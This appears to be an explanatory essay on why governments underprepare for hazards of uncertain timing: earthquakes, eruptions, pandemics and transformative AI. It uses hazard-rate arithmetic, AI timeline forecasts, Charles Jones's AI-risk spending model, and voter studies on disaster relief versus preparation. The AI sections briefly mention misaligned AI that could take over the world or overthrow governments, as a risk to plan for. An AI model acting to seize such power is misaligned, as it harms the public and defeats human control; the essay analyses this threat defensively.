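# Why institutions underprepare for events whose timing cannot be predicted, from earthquakes to transformative AI

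## What does it mean to prepare for an event that has no date?

The Alpine Fault runs for about 600 kilometres through New Zealand's South Island. Researchers who studied its ruptures over the past 4,000 years wrote in The Conversation that they occurred every 250 years on average. Its last major earthquake was in 1717. Victoria University of Wellington's *Alpine Fault quake risk higher than experts thought* (2021) puts the chance of a damaging earthquake on the fault before 2068 at about 75%, and the chance that such an earthquake would reach magnitude 8 or more at about 82%. The fault will rupture again, but nobody can predict the year. It could happen next week, or after everyone now working in New Zealand's emergency services has retired.

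Very large eruptions and pandemics present the same difficulty. Each is close to certain over a long enough period, but no one can predict when the next will occur, and institutions tend to spend less on preparing for it than the expected losses would justify. Artificial intelligence now raises a similar question. Many researchers expect AI that would transform the economy and the pace of science, but their estimates of when it will arrive differ by decades.

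### Preparation, relief and the hazard rate

Preparation is spending before an event to reduce its harm, on things such as stronger buildings, monitoring, stockpiles, plans and trained staff. GNS Science's *Alpine Fault magnitude 8 (AF8)* describes a New Zealand programme of this kind for the Alpine Fault, combining scientific modelling with response planning and work in local communities. Relief is spending after the event, on rescue, compensation and rebuilding. A government decides on relief knowing what has happened and when, but it has to decide on preparation without that knowledge, often in budget after budget while nothing happens.

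The hazard rate is the chance per year that the event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the rate is a constant *h*, the chance of at least one event in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ. At a constant rate, the Alpine Fault's 75% chance of an earthquake over 50 years corresponds to a hazard rate of about 2.7% a year. The risk looks much less urgent one year at a time, because there is a 97% chance of no earthquake in any given year and an even chance of none for 25 years.

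The constant rate is a simplification, and a fairly crude one for faults. If Alpine Fault ruptures came at random with an average gap of 250 years, the chance of one in the next 50 years would be about 18%. The published figure is four times as high because past ruptures came at fairly regular intervals and three centuries have passed since the last. The hazard rate of such a fault rises with the time since its last rupture. Japan's government recalculates its earthquake probabilities each January, and in 2026 its figure for a magnitude 7.8 to 8.5 earthquake off Nemuro, in Hokkaido, within 30 years rose from around 80% to around 90%. The increase came from the passage of time rather than a new discovery, since the probability keeps rising until the earthquake comes, according to Jiji Press' *Megaquake Probability Off Nemuro Rises to around 90 Pct* (2026).

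A preparation's lead time is how long it takes to become effective after the decision to pay for it. Its depreciation is the share of its usefulness that it loses each year as stocks expire, staff leave or the threat changes. If strengthening a hospital takes five years and the hazard rate is 2.7% a year, there is about a 13% chance that the earthquake arrives before the work is finished. A stock of medical supplies with a shelf life of five years is ready almost at once, but at the same hazard rate there is an even chance that it will have to be replaced five times before anyone needs it.

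Large earthquakes, eruptions and pandemics are discontinuities, meaning they change conditions faster than institutions can build a response from nothing. Waiting for the event and then reacting would avoid both problems only if the event were slow.

### When, whether and how bad

Timing uncertainty means not knowing when an event will come. People easily confuse it with uncertainty about whether the event will come at all or how severe it will be, and a single headline probability often combines all three. The Alpine Fault figures separate them unusually clearly. The fault is, for practical purposes, certain to rupture. The 75% is the chance that it ruptures before 2068, and the 82% is the chance that the resulting earthquake is magnitude 8 or more. Multiplying them gives roughly a 60% chance of an earthquake that large before 2068, provided that the size of the rupture does not depend on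 when it comes.

Evidence can improve the estimate of one of these quantities without improving another. Before the 2021 study, scientists used layers of sediment beside the fault in northern Fiordland to put the chance of a rupture within 50 years at about 30%. The 2021 study used data from 20 past earthquakes along 350 kilometres of the fault, and the estimate more than doubled. Scientists then knew the hazard rate much better but were no more able to predict the date of the next rupture.

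A planner who doubts that an event will ever occur may reasonably spend nothing on preparing for it. Uncertainty about timing alone is a weaker excuse, because the preparation will eventually be needed, though perhaps after it has decayed.

### Three hazards and their rates

The most closely watched official figure for earthquakes is probably the one for the Nankai Trough, off Japan's Pacific coast, where the government expects an earthquake of magnitude 8 to 9. Until September 2025, the 30-year probability was "around 80%". The Earthquake Research Committee then widened it to about 60% to 90% or higher, because old measurements of ground uplift at Muroto Port had proved unreliable and strain on the plates builds up unevenly. "An actual earthquake is an unpredictable natural phenomenon," said Naoshi Hirata, an honorary professor at the University of Tokyo, in Jiji Press' *Japan Revises Nankai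 Trough Megaquake Probability* (2025). JST's *Nankai Trough megaquake* (2025) explains that the committee also published a second range, 20% to 50%, from a model it uses for earthquakes in other regions. Both ranges fall in the highest of the government's three risk classes. The higher range was still the one in public use in July 2026, when South China Morning Post's *Tsunami from Japan megaquake could destroy 2 million cars* (2026) cited it.

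As constant yearly rates, the higher range is 3% to 7% or more, and the lower one is 0.7% to 2.3%. So the official estimates of the hazard rate for one of the best-studied faults in the world span a factor of about ten. Planners there don't know the date and are also quite uncertain about the odds.

Eruptions of magnitude 7 are rarer. Sulphur traces in ice cores suggest that one occurs about every 625 years, twice as often as scientists had thought, which gives a chance of about one in six over the next hundred years. These figures come from a 2022 comment in *Nature* by the volcano researchers Mike Cassidy and Lara Mani, which the University of Birmingham's *Risk of volcano catastrophe ‘a roll of the dice’, say experts* summarises. At a constant rate, the chance is about 0.16% a year, or a little under 5% over 30 years. The last such eruption, of Mount Tambora in Indonesia in 1815, killed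 an estimated 100,000 people locally and cooled the planet by about a degree, and crop failures and famine followed. Geologists know the location of only a handful of the 97 large eruptions of the past 60,000 years, so the next may come from a volcano that nobody is watching. Cassidy told Eos that pandemics receive $10 billion a year in funding while volcanoes get "next to nothing".

The record of pandemics is shorter, and people keep changing the conditions in which pandemics start. Marco Marani and colleagues, in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2021), compiled epidemics since 1600 and estimated the yearly chance of one as intense as the 1918 influenza. That chance ranged from 0.3% to 1.9% depending on the period, because the rate of new outbreaks varied so much. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be between 9% and 44%.

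### How wide the AI forecasts are

Transformative AI is AI that could change the world on the scale of an industrial revolution, for example by doubling the rate of scientific progress. An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the year when transformative AI, or another specified level of AI, arrives. The comparison with natural hazards is limited, mainly because there is no record of past arrivals of transformative AI and people choose how fast to build it.

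The philosopher Toby Ord gives a probability distribution for when transformative AI will arrive in *Broad Timelines*, an essay published by the research group Forethought in 2026. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. The interval is wide because well-informed people persistently disagree, and most of them, when asked carefully, are very unsure themselves. Ord then draws lessons for how to spread effort across early and late arrivals.

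Its main example is a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* and a prominent figure among those who expect transformative AI soon. In early 2026, his probability distribution for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks peaked in 2028, but the chance of arrival by then was only 27%. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord divides this distribution by US presidential term: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after, and 24% for everything later.

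Those shares imply a hazard rate that rises and then falls. If the AI has not arrived before a term begins, the chance that it arrives during that term is 28% for the current term, 49% for the next and 35% for the third. A fault differs because it stores strain while it is quiet, so each quiet year brings the rupture closer. But if 2033 arrived without such AI, the likelier explanation would be that the problem is harder than it had looked.

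Surveys of larger groups give later dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), reports a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A year earlier, the medians were 2060 and 2164. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), a loose term for AI of about human ability, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. The site's criteria for AGI are easier to meet than many definitions, however.

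A more recent panel was asked about occurrence, timing and severity separately. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median forecast for the year is 2050, with a 25% chance that it comes before 2039 and a 25% chance that it comes after 2065, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Together, these forecasts imply about a 40% chance by 2050. The experts also gave a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be comparable to electricity's, a 24% chance that it would be closer to agriculture's, and an 11% chance that it would rank with the rise of humans. It is settled that the Alpine Fault will rupture, but experts are still uncertain about whether AGI will arrive, when it might, and how large AI's effects will be.

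The panel's dates may already be too late. It expected the best model at the end of 2026 to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. A model had already reached 3.1 hours by 8 May, before the survey closed. Forecasters have generally underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters (people with the best records on geopolitical questions) had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were the main exception and had slightly overestimated it.

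### The forecasts of November 2026

In November 2026, several well-known forecasters moved their AI timelines sharply earlier. The immediate cause was a report by the evaluation group METR, which estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with most of the speed-up due to AI itself. Kokotajlo's group had published new forecasts less than three months before, and even under its most aggressive modelling, the chance of so large an effect by November was below 4%. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), including Kokotajlo, now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This is the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate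 all white-collar work arrives before 2028.

Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, would have said superintelligence was at least "the better part of a decade" away. By 13 November, Patel expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027, according to his essay *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Three days later, Patel published *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview in which the head of the Alignment Research Center saw a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if there was no slowdown.

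Others changed their forecasts less. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read commentary on AI, agreed with the direction of these updates but kept the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 under 50%. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave a median of 2040 for full automation.

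| Forecast | Made in | What arrives | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey in Sarma and colleagues | 2023 | Full automation of labour | Median 2116 |
| Survey in Sarma and colleagues | 2023 | Machines that outperform humans at every task | Median 2047 |
| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AGI, by agreement of most of the panel | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| Erdil, in Patel | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
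| Ord, in Forethought | 2026 | AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if misaligned | Median 2038 |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI equal to the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027, absent a slowdown |

Part of the spread comes from differences in the questions, shown in the third column. The two medians from the 2023 survey are 69 years apart, and only the question can explain the gap, since the field and the year were the same. Sarma and colleagues separate the first existence of a capability, probably inside the company that built it, from its wide deployment and from measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. The panel's definition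 is also strict. It requires a commercially available system that beats the 90th-percentile professional on most tasks in every desk occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A company could run a superhuman AI researcher internally for some time before any system met that definition.

Forecasters disagree even when they define the event in the same way. Sarma and colleagues point out that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Kokotajlo and Erdil, for example, debated the same event, in which AI systems improve AI research on a fixed stock of computing power, in a loop that runs a long way before it fizzles out. Kokotajlo thinks this is more likely than not within about three years. Erdil finds the evidence too thin for that and puts the probability at 10% to 20%. Spread evenly over three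 years, Erdil's figure is a hazard rate of 3.5% to 7% a year, about the same as the higher official range implies for the Nankai Trough.

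## How much preparation is worth paying for when the date is unknown?

An institution underprepares when it rejects a measure that would cost less than the losses the measure is expected to prevent. To apply that test, a planner has to value a measure that may be needed on an unknown day or never. The planner can use the hazard rate to calculate that value.

### The value of a preparation

Suppose a city is considering a preparation that works as soon as the city pays for it, and that would avert a loss of *B* if the event came today. The hazard rate is *h*, the city discounts future benefits at a rate *r* a year, and the preparation depreciates at a rate *d*. The chance of no event before year *t* is exp(−*ht*), so the first event comes around year *t* at a rate of *h* × exp(−*ht*). By then, discounting and depreciation have reduced the benefit to *B* × exp(−(*r* + *d*)*t*). Multiplying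 the two and adding up over all future years gives the value today:

*V* = *hB* / (*h* + *r* + *d*)

With an avoided loss of $6 billion, a discount rate of 3%, depreciation of 2% and a hazard rate of 1%, the preparation is worth $1 billion. If the hazard rate is 5% instead, it is worth $3 billion. In each case, the city should pay up to that amount, even though it doesn't know which year the event will occur.

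Most preparations also have a lead time. If the work takes *L* years, it helps only if no event comes before it is finished, which has a probability of exp(−*hL*), and every benefit arrives *L* years later. Together, these effects multiply the value by exp(−(*h* + *r*)*L*). A lead time of ten years cuts the $3 billion to about $1.35 billion.

| Hazard rate per year | Value if it works at once | Value if it takes ten years |
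|---|---|---|
| 0.16% (magnitude 7 eruption) | $0.19 billion | $0.14 billion |
| 1% | $1.00 billion | $0.67 billion |
| 2.7% (Alpine Fault) | $2.10 billion | $1.19 billion |
| 5% | $3.00 billion | $1.35 billion |
| 10% | $4.00 billion | $1.09 billion |
| 20% | $4.80 billion | $0.48 billion |

The value rises more slowly than the hazard rate because it can never exceed *B*, so disagreement about the rate is less of an obstacle than it might seem. Official estimates for the Nankai Trough differ tenfold, from 0.7% to 7% a year, but the value of a quick preparation would differ only fivefold, from $0.7 billion to $3.5 billion. A $500 million project would be worth its cost at either estimate.

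The value of the slow preparation peaks at a hazard rate of 5% and falls at higher rates, because the event becomes likely to arrive before the work is done. So news that an event is closer always strengthens the case for quick preparations, but beyond some point it weakens the case for slow ones.

The formula can also be used to calculate how much the city should be willing to pay for upkeep. At a hazard rate of 1%, preventing the 2% depreciation would raise the value from $1 billion to $1.5 billion, which would be worthwhile if upkeep cost less than $20 million a year. At a hazard rate of 5%, the limit is $60 million a year.

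These values are probably too low. They cover only the first event, although a sea wall may survive to stop a second tsunami. They are also calculated as if a dollar lost in a disaster mattered no more than a dollar lost in an ordinary year, when people are richer.

The formula values one preparation at a time. A whole budget should grow until the next dollar would avert less than a dollar of expected loss, which can happen early. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes Gordon and Loeb's 2002 proof that, under broad assumptions about how security spending reduces the chance of a breach, the best information security budget never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss and is often much smaller. An institution that spends far less than its expected losses is therefore underpreparing only if it is passing up preparations that would avert more expected loss than they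 cost.

### An uncertain date

Uncertainty about when an event will come can make preparation slightly more valuable. Suppose a preparation works at once and doesn't depreciate, and the event will certainly come in year 20. At a 3% discount rate, each dollar of avoided loss is worth 55 cents today. If the event is instead equally likely to come in year 5 or year 35, the average date is still year 20, but a dollar of avoided loss is worth 61 cents. The value rises because moving the event from year 20 to year 5 adds 31 cents, while moving it to year 35 subtracts only 20.

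The result is very different for a preparation that takes ten years to build. If the event is certain to come in year 20, the preparation is ready in time and is still worth 55 cents per dollar of avoided loss. If the event is equally likely to come in year 5 or year 35, the preparation won't be ready for the earlier date, and its value falls to 18 cents. Timing uncertainty is a reason to prefer quick preparations to slow ones, and perhaps to pay extra to shorten a lead time, but it is not by itself a reason to prepare less.

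Economists call a fixed prize with a random date a time lottery. Under the standard theory, in which people maximise expected discounted utility, everyone should prefer the lottery to receiving the prize on its average date. DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues (2020), in *Time lotteries and stochastic impatience*, tested this with real incentives and found that almost all subjects violated it. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) reports that 2.9% of the subjects took the riskier date in all five choices and 12.4% always took the safer one. The rest switched between the two. The prizes were for the subjects themselves, so the results are weak evidence about public budgets, but they suggest that few people find the standard rule natural.

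Knowing the date would still be useful, because a planner could delay the purchase. If the quick preparation costs $1 billion and averts a loss of $6 billion, buying it just before an event known to come in year 20 has a net value today of about $2.8 billion. Buying it now, when the event is equally likely to come in year 5 or year 35, has a net value of about $2.7 billion. In this example, not knowing the date costs the planner about $0.1 billion, while refusing to prepare for that reason would cost the whole $2.7 billion.

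### When it is rational to wait

If the hazard rate *h* is constant and there is nothing to learn by waiting, delaying a preparation by a year multiplies its net value by exp(−(*h* + *r*)), where *r* is the discount rate. At a hazard rate of 5% and a discount rate of 3%, the preparation loses about 8% of its net value for each year of delay. Under these assumptions, a preparation that will be worth buying next year is worth buying now.

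Waiting can be better than buying now if the price is falling, or if the hazard rate is low now and will rise later, as on a fault that has just ruptured. The most important case is a reliable warning and a fast response. For the $1 billion preparation, with a hazard rate of 5% and depreciation of 2%, buying now has a net value of $2 billion. If a warning always came just before the event, waiting for it would have a net value of about $3.1 billion, because the city would pay only when it had to and nothing would depreciate in the meantime. Waiting is therefore better as long as the chance of a timely warning is above about 64%. These figures ignore the cost of false alarms, and waiting is worth nothing if the preparation takes longer to build than the warning allows.

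Asteroids come closest to meeting these conditions. The economist Judith Chevalier discusses them in *Existential AI risk* (2025), a response to work by Charles Jones on AI spending. If astronomers detect an asteroid several years before impact, a space agency may eventually be able to deflect it almost every time. It then makes sense to build a deflection mission only once astronomers have found an asteroid to deflect. But waiting is safe only because of earlier spending. In 2005, the US Congress required NASA to find at least 90% of near-Earth objects 140 metres or larger by 2020, although it gave the work little money at first. Serious work on deflection began in 2015, and in 2022 NASA's DART mission changed the path of a harmless asteroid.

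Waiting does more harm when a preparation reduces the hazard rate itself. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company that divides its computing power between improving its models, making them safer and serving customers. Knowledge from safety research lowers the danger at every later date, so it gives more protection the earlier the company has it. In the baseline case, the company should therefore give safety research more computing power, relative to serving customers, near the start than later. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* addresses the larger problem of how a funder should spread its money over the years.

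The chance to learn more can also be a reason to delay the technology instead of the preparation. Gan cites work by Acemoglu and Lensman in which society gradually learns how risky a new technology is, and the best policy is to adopt it gradually. A planner could accept that argument and still start preparing immediately.

### Jones's model of spending on AI risk

The best-known attempt to calculate a budget for reducing AI risk is *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025). The paper starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large.

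In the model, a representative person divides income between consumption *c* and spending *x* on reducing the risk. There is a single chance of extinction, δ(*x*), at the end of a period of *T* years. A survivor's remaining life is worth *V*, discounted by a factor β. The best level of spending satisfies a first-order condition:

*u*′(*c*) = −δ′(*x*)β*V*

A person should keep spending to reduce the risk until one more dollar spent that way is worth the same as one more dollar of consumption. The value of a dollar spent on reducing risk is the reduction it buys, multiplied by the value of the life at stake.

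Jones rearranges the condition to find the share of income *s* that should be spent on reducing the risk. The ratio *s*/(1 − *s*) equals the effectiveness of spending, times the remaining risk, times the value of remaining life as a multiple of yearly consumption. Effectiveness is an elasticity, the percentage fall in risk from a 1% increase in spending. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, or 180 times yearly consumption per person. With an elasticity of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the product is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so spending about 1.8% of GDP could be justified.

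The full model assumes a curve for how spending reduces risk. In the baseline, the danger arrives after ten years, and the risk is 1% without any spending. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending one year's entire GDP would remove half of the removable part. Optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The optimum falls to 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. It is 16.9% if the danger is five years away and 10.2% if it is 20 years away.

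Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn inputs, including a risk between 0% and 2% and a date between 5 and 20 years away. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. These figures exclude the value of future generations. The date varies between runs, but the person in each run knows it, so the model doesn't really account for uncertainty about timing.

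In 33% of the runs, the best budget was zero because even the first dollar would do too little good. Jones approximates this test by multiplying three numbers: the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years, and the value of eliminating all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. If the product is below 1, the best budget is zero. In the baseline it is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. It would fall to 0.6 if spending were five times less effective, or to 0.3 if the risk were 0.1%.

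Jones is still confident that spending should rise. "The right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now," he told Gilson (2026), whose article for Stanford's business school puts that number at 1% of US GDP or more, over $310 billion a year.

### How much risk would the money remove?

The weakest input is the effectiveness of spending. In slides from August 2025, Jones restates the baseline assumption that spending a year's GDP reduces the risk from 1% to 0.75%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, but it would cost about $86,000 per person. Even the first dollars, which are the most effective on Jones's curve, would return only about 40 cents each.

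This is hard to reconcile with an optimum of 15.8%. Over ten years, that share adds up to 1.58 years of GDP, while Jones values eliminating all the removable risk at only 0.6 years of GDP. The discrepancy seems to arise because Jones counts the effect of ten years of spending but weighs the value of life against the consumption given up in one year. If the cost covers all ten years, the product in the test for zero spending falls from 3 to 0.3, and the baseline optimum is zero. The rough figure of 1.8% becomes 0.18% a year. In the simulations, the average optimum would fall, and the optimum would be zero more often.

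Large spending can still be justified, but only under stronger assumptions. If the cost is counted over all ten years, the optimum in Jones's equation is above zero only when the risk is more than about 2.4%. At 5%, the lower of the median estimates that Jones quotes from a survey of AI researchers, the optimum is about 8% of GDP a year. With a 1% risk and Jones's modest allowance for future generations, it is about 5% of GDP a year. With a 1% risk and no such allowance, spending even 1% of GDP a year would be optimal only if spending a full year's GDP eliminated about 87% of the removable risk, instead of half.

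Nobody has evidence about what spending a year's GDP would achieve, and that effect may be a poor guide to the effect of smaller sums. Jones's August slides describe spending $100 billion, about a third of 1% of GDP, as straightforward to justify. The lives of 340 million Americans at $10 million each are worth $3,400 trillion, so $100 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by 0.003 percentage points, from 1% to 0.997%. On the baseline curve, it would lower the risk by only about 0.0012 points, so the first $100 billion would have to be about two and a half times as effective as Jones assumes to break even.

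That is plausible, since the field started with very little funding. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites an estimate that about $50 million went towards reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. The best projects in a small field are often cheap, but the field probably could not quickly put 2,000 times as much money to good use.

Jones's guesses about effectiveness have changed. In slides from July 2025, Jones reached the same 1.8% with an elasticity of 0.1 and a risk of 0.1%, where the paper had used 0.01 and 1%. Jones ends the slides by asking what evidence there is that such spending is effective. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, questions the same input in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* and asks what the money would buy. Many proposals for reducing the risk would also affect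 AI development, so their cost would not appear in a research budget. Lashkari also points out that the model is static, while information about the danger arrives over time. A planner who could learn from the first few billion dollars would have good reason to spend in stages.

Other calculations do not settle the question. Growiec and Prettner find that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance of extinction 50 years later. But that figure assumes the spending is certain to remove the risk completely, so it is closer to an upper limit than a budget. Spending is much more effective in Gan's model. Moving computing power from customers to safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller. Customers receive 11.5% less service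 during an 18-month period of rapid progress as a result. Gan describes these results as conditional on a scenario built from risk judgments.

The effectiveness of spending is much better understood for asteroids, yet the United States still spends far less than Jones's method would recommend. Chevalier estimates, generously, that the US programme cost $3 billion and reduced the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. That implies a value of about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's method would use. The estimate is rough and rests on a guess that the programme halved the risk. Chevalier suggests that the public may find such small probabilities hard to judge and that each country has an incentive to let others pay.

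## Do voters and budgets discourage preparation?

An event with a 1% chance of happening each year has about a 4% chance within a four-year term. A mayor who pays for preparation bears the cost immediately, but the event will probably happen under a successor. Even the Alpine Fault, with a hazard rate of about 2.7% a year, has only about a 10% chance of producing an earthquake within one term.

In the previous section's example, a city facing a 1% hazard rate should pay up to $1 billion for a preparation that works immediately. Only about $210 million of that value comes from the first four years. A mayor who counted only those years would reject the project if it cost $300 million, and would see no value in one that took five years to build.

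This assumes that the mayor gets credit only if disaster strikes. If voters rewarded the spending itself, the length of the term would matter much less.

### Votes for relief, none for preparation

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with votes in 3,141 US counties in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They looked at changes within each county and allowed for national swings, so the results don't simply reflect lasting differences between counties in disaster risk or party loyalty. An increase in relief from $1 to $10 a person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the president's party. On average, each extra vote corresponded to about $27,000 of relief. Spending on preparation had no detectable effect on the vote.

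Federal disaster spending was consistent with those incentives. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparation. Relief spending rose from $5 a person in the three years before the 1988 election to $68 in the three years before the 2004 election. Preparation spending fell from $1.41 to $0.53 a person, excluding fire department grants that mostly concerned terrorism. Counties that had voted more heavily for the president's party received more relief money, but not significantly more preparation money.

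Healy and Malhotra compared damage in each county with preparation spending over the previous two election cycles to estimate what preparation was worth. A 1% increase in that spending, or about $6.7 million, was associated with a 0.105% fall in damage over the following cycle, or about $49 million. This is a saving of $7.37 for each dollar spent. The saving rises to about $15 when later cycles are included, assuming 4% interest and 6% depreciation a year.

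These figures are imprecise. The standard error of the first implies a 95% range of about $1.60 to $13, all of it above the break-even point. The figures are also averages over past projects, and the next project would probably achieve less because governments tend to choose the most urgent work first.

Healy and Malhotra consider five reasons why voters might reward relief and ignore preparation, and test most of them.

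| Possible reason | How it would work | What the data showed |
|---|---|---|
| Private benefits | Relief is mostly payments to individuals, while preparation is mostly shared works such as levees | Some support: only relief paid to individuals won votes |
| Visibility | Voters and the news media notice relief and overlook preparation | Larger projects won no more votes than small ones, but there were no data on news coverage |
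| Delayed credit | The benefits arrive after the incumbent has left | Projects started and finished within one term won no votes either |
| No comparison | Voters can't see the damage that would have happened without preparation | No test |
| Shortsightedness | Voters care mainly about immediate benefits | Spending in the year before an election had about the same effect as spending over three years |

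The test of delayed credit is weaker than it looks because a levee finished within a term may not face a flood for years. The first explanation is also hard to settle because only 0.4% of preparation spending went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would reward it. Healy and Malhotra nevertheless conclude that "voters seem interested only in the cure".

### Asking voters directly

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, object that this conclusion infers what voters want from how they vote. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. They explained the difference between relief and prevention (their word for preparation), then asked which the government should put first. In 2021, 69% chose prevention and 20% chose relief. Majorities of Republicans, Trump voters and people with little trust in government also chose prevention.

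Survey respondents can easily approve of prevention, so the researchers made the choice harder by showing them nine arguments for putting prevention first and ten for putting relief first. Prevention led by 19 points on a 100-point scale when respondents had read only the arguments in favour of each option, and by 17 when they had read both sets.

They also described a governor seeking re-election who had either "increased taxes and cut other government programs" to pay for prevention or relief, or refused to spend more to avoid those measures. Spending more on prevention raised the share of respondents who would definitely vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for relief. Across the whole voting scale, the gain from prevention was 3.3 times the gain from relief.

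Gilens and colleagues found 12 state ballot measures between 1990 and 2022 that dealt only with preparing for natural disasters. State legislatures had placed 11 of them on general-election ballots, and voters approved nine (82%), compared with 75% of all such referendums. One more defeat would have put the rate below 75%, and some of the votes followed a disaster. The comparison suggests that preparation is about as popular as other proposals that legislatures put to voters, which would still be surprising if the public didn't care about it.

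The surveys did not use random samples. Support for more spending on prevention fell by 6.6 points between 2021 and 2023, as Covid-19 faded from the news, but respondents in 2023 still put prevention ahead of relief.

An earlier survey found a more even split. Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, asked 2,618 Americans how to divide $100 million between preparation and relief. The median answer gave 48% to preparation, a far larger share than it receives in practice. By Bechtel and Mannino's count, the federal government spent about 30 times as much on relief as on preparation between 1985 and 2010.

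People who had lived through a disaster did not want more preparation than others, whether the researchers measured that experience by respondents' own accounts or by county records of damage and injuries. People who were more patient wanted more preparation. Telling respondents that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion had a modest effect, raising the amount they gave to preparation by about $5 million.

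Bechtel and Mannino also asked respondents about a dam that would reduce flood damage by $20 million, and varied its price. Most respondents liked the dam, but its price hardly affected their support, which averaged about 63 out of 100 when the dam cost $14 million and 68 when it cost $2 million. Precise estimates of the return on preparation may therefore do little to change public opinion.

### Misjudged voters and doubtful results

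Legislators seem to underestimate public support for disaster preparation. In a 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, members of the public wanted their states to spend about six times what the states were spending on both preparation and relief. State legislators thought their constituents cared more about relief than preparation, and were more willing to fund relief, according to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*. A legislator who believes this has little reason to fund preparation or publicize it. Voters then have nothing to reward, and their lack of response seems to confirm the legislator's belief.

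Voters may also doubt that preparation works. Hartmann (2023), in *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, tested this in southern Malawi, where floods come almost every year. Each of 810 villagers saw six pairs of imaginary parliamentary candidates, whose records during a recent flood varied at random, and chose one candidate from each pair. Working hard on a preparedness plan raised support for a candidate by 5 percentage points, while attending meetings to coordinate relief raised it by 9. Support rose by 11 points for a plan that had limited the damage, 12 for a donation to the village, and 16 for a visit to the disaster site. The difference between 11 and 12 is small enough to be chance.

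Hartmann infers that voters value successful preparation but don't expect the effort to succeed. That inference is somewhat weak, because respondents learned whether each candidate's plan had worked and so had little left to guess about. The experiment does show that people reward preparation about as much as relief when they know it has worked, though they seldom know this outside an experiment.

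### Preparation that voters can see

What the voters knew largely explains the apparent conflict between these studies. Healy and Malhotra studied real elections, in which most people probably didn't know what the federal government had spent on flood control in their county. Gilens and colleagues told their respondents what the governor had spent and what it had cost. So voters can favour preparation and still not reward it, because they rarely see it.

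In the late 1990s, the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) made preparation unusually visible through Project Impact, which gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and worked directly with local businesses and community leaders. Healy and Malhotra found that the change in the Democratic vote between 1996 and 2000 was 1.9 points more favourable in participating counties than elsewhere. They call this result only suggestive because the counties may have differed in other ways. The Bush administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day of the Nisqually earthquake in the Puget Sound area, where Project Impact reportedly helped to limit the damage.

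Visibility is probably only part of the explanation. Voters can easily see debris being cleared, yet that kind of relief won no votes in Healy and Malhotra's data. People who receive a payment also have a personal reason to remember it. Gilens and colleagues suggest that officials may respond more to small groups with strong demands than to broad support. A survey about disasters also can't measure how much preparation would matter in an election fought mainly over other issues.

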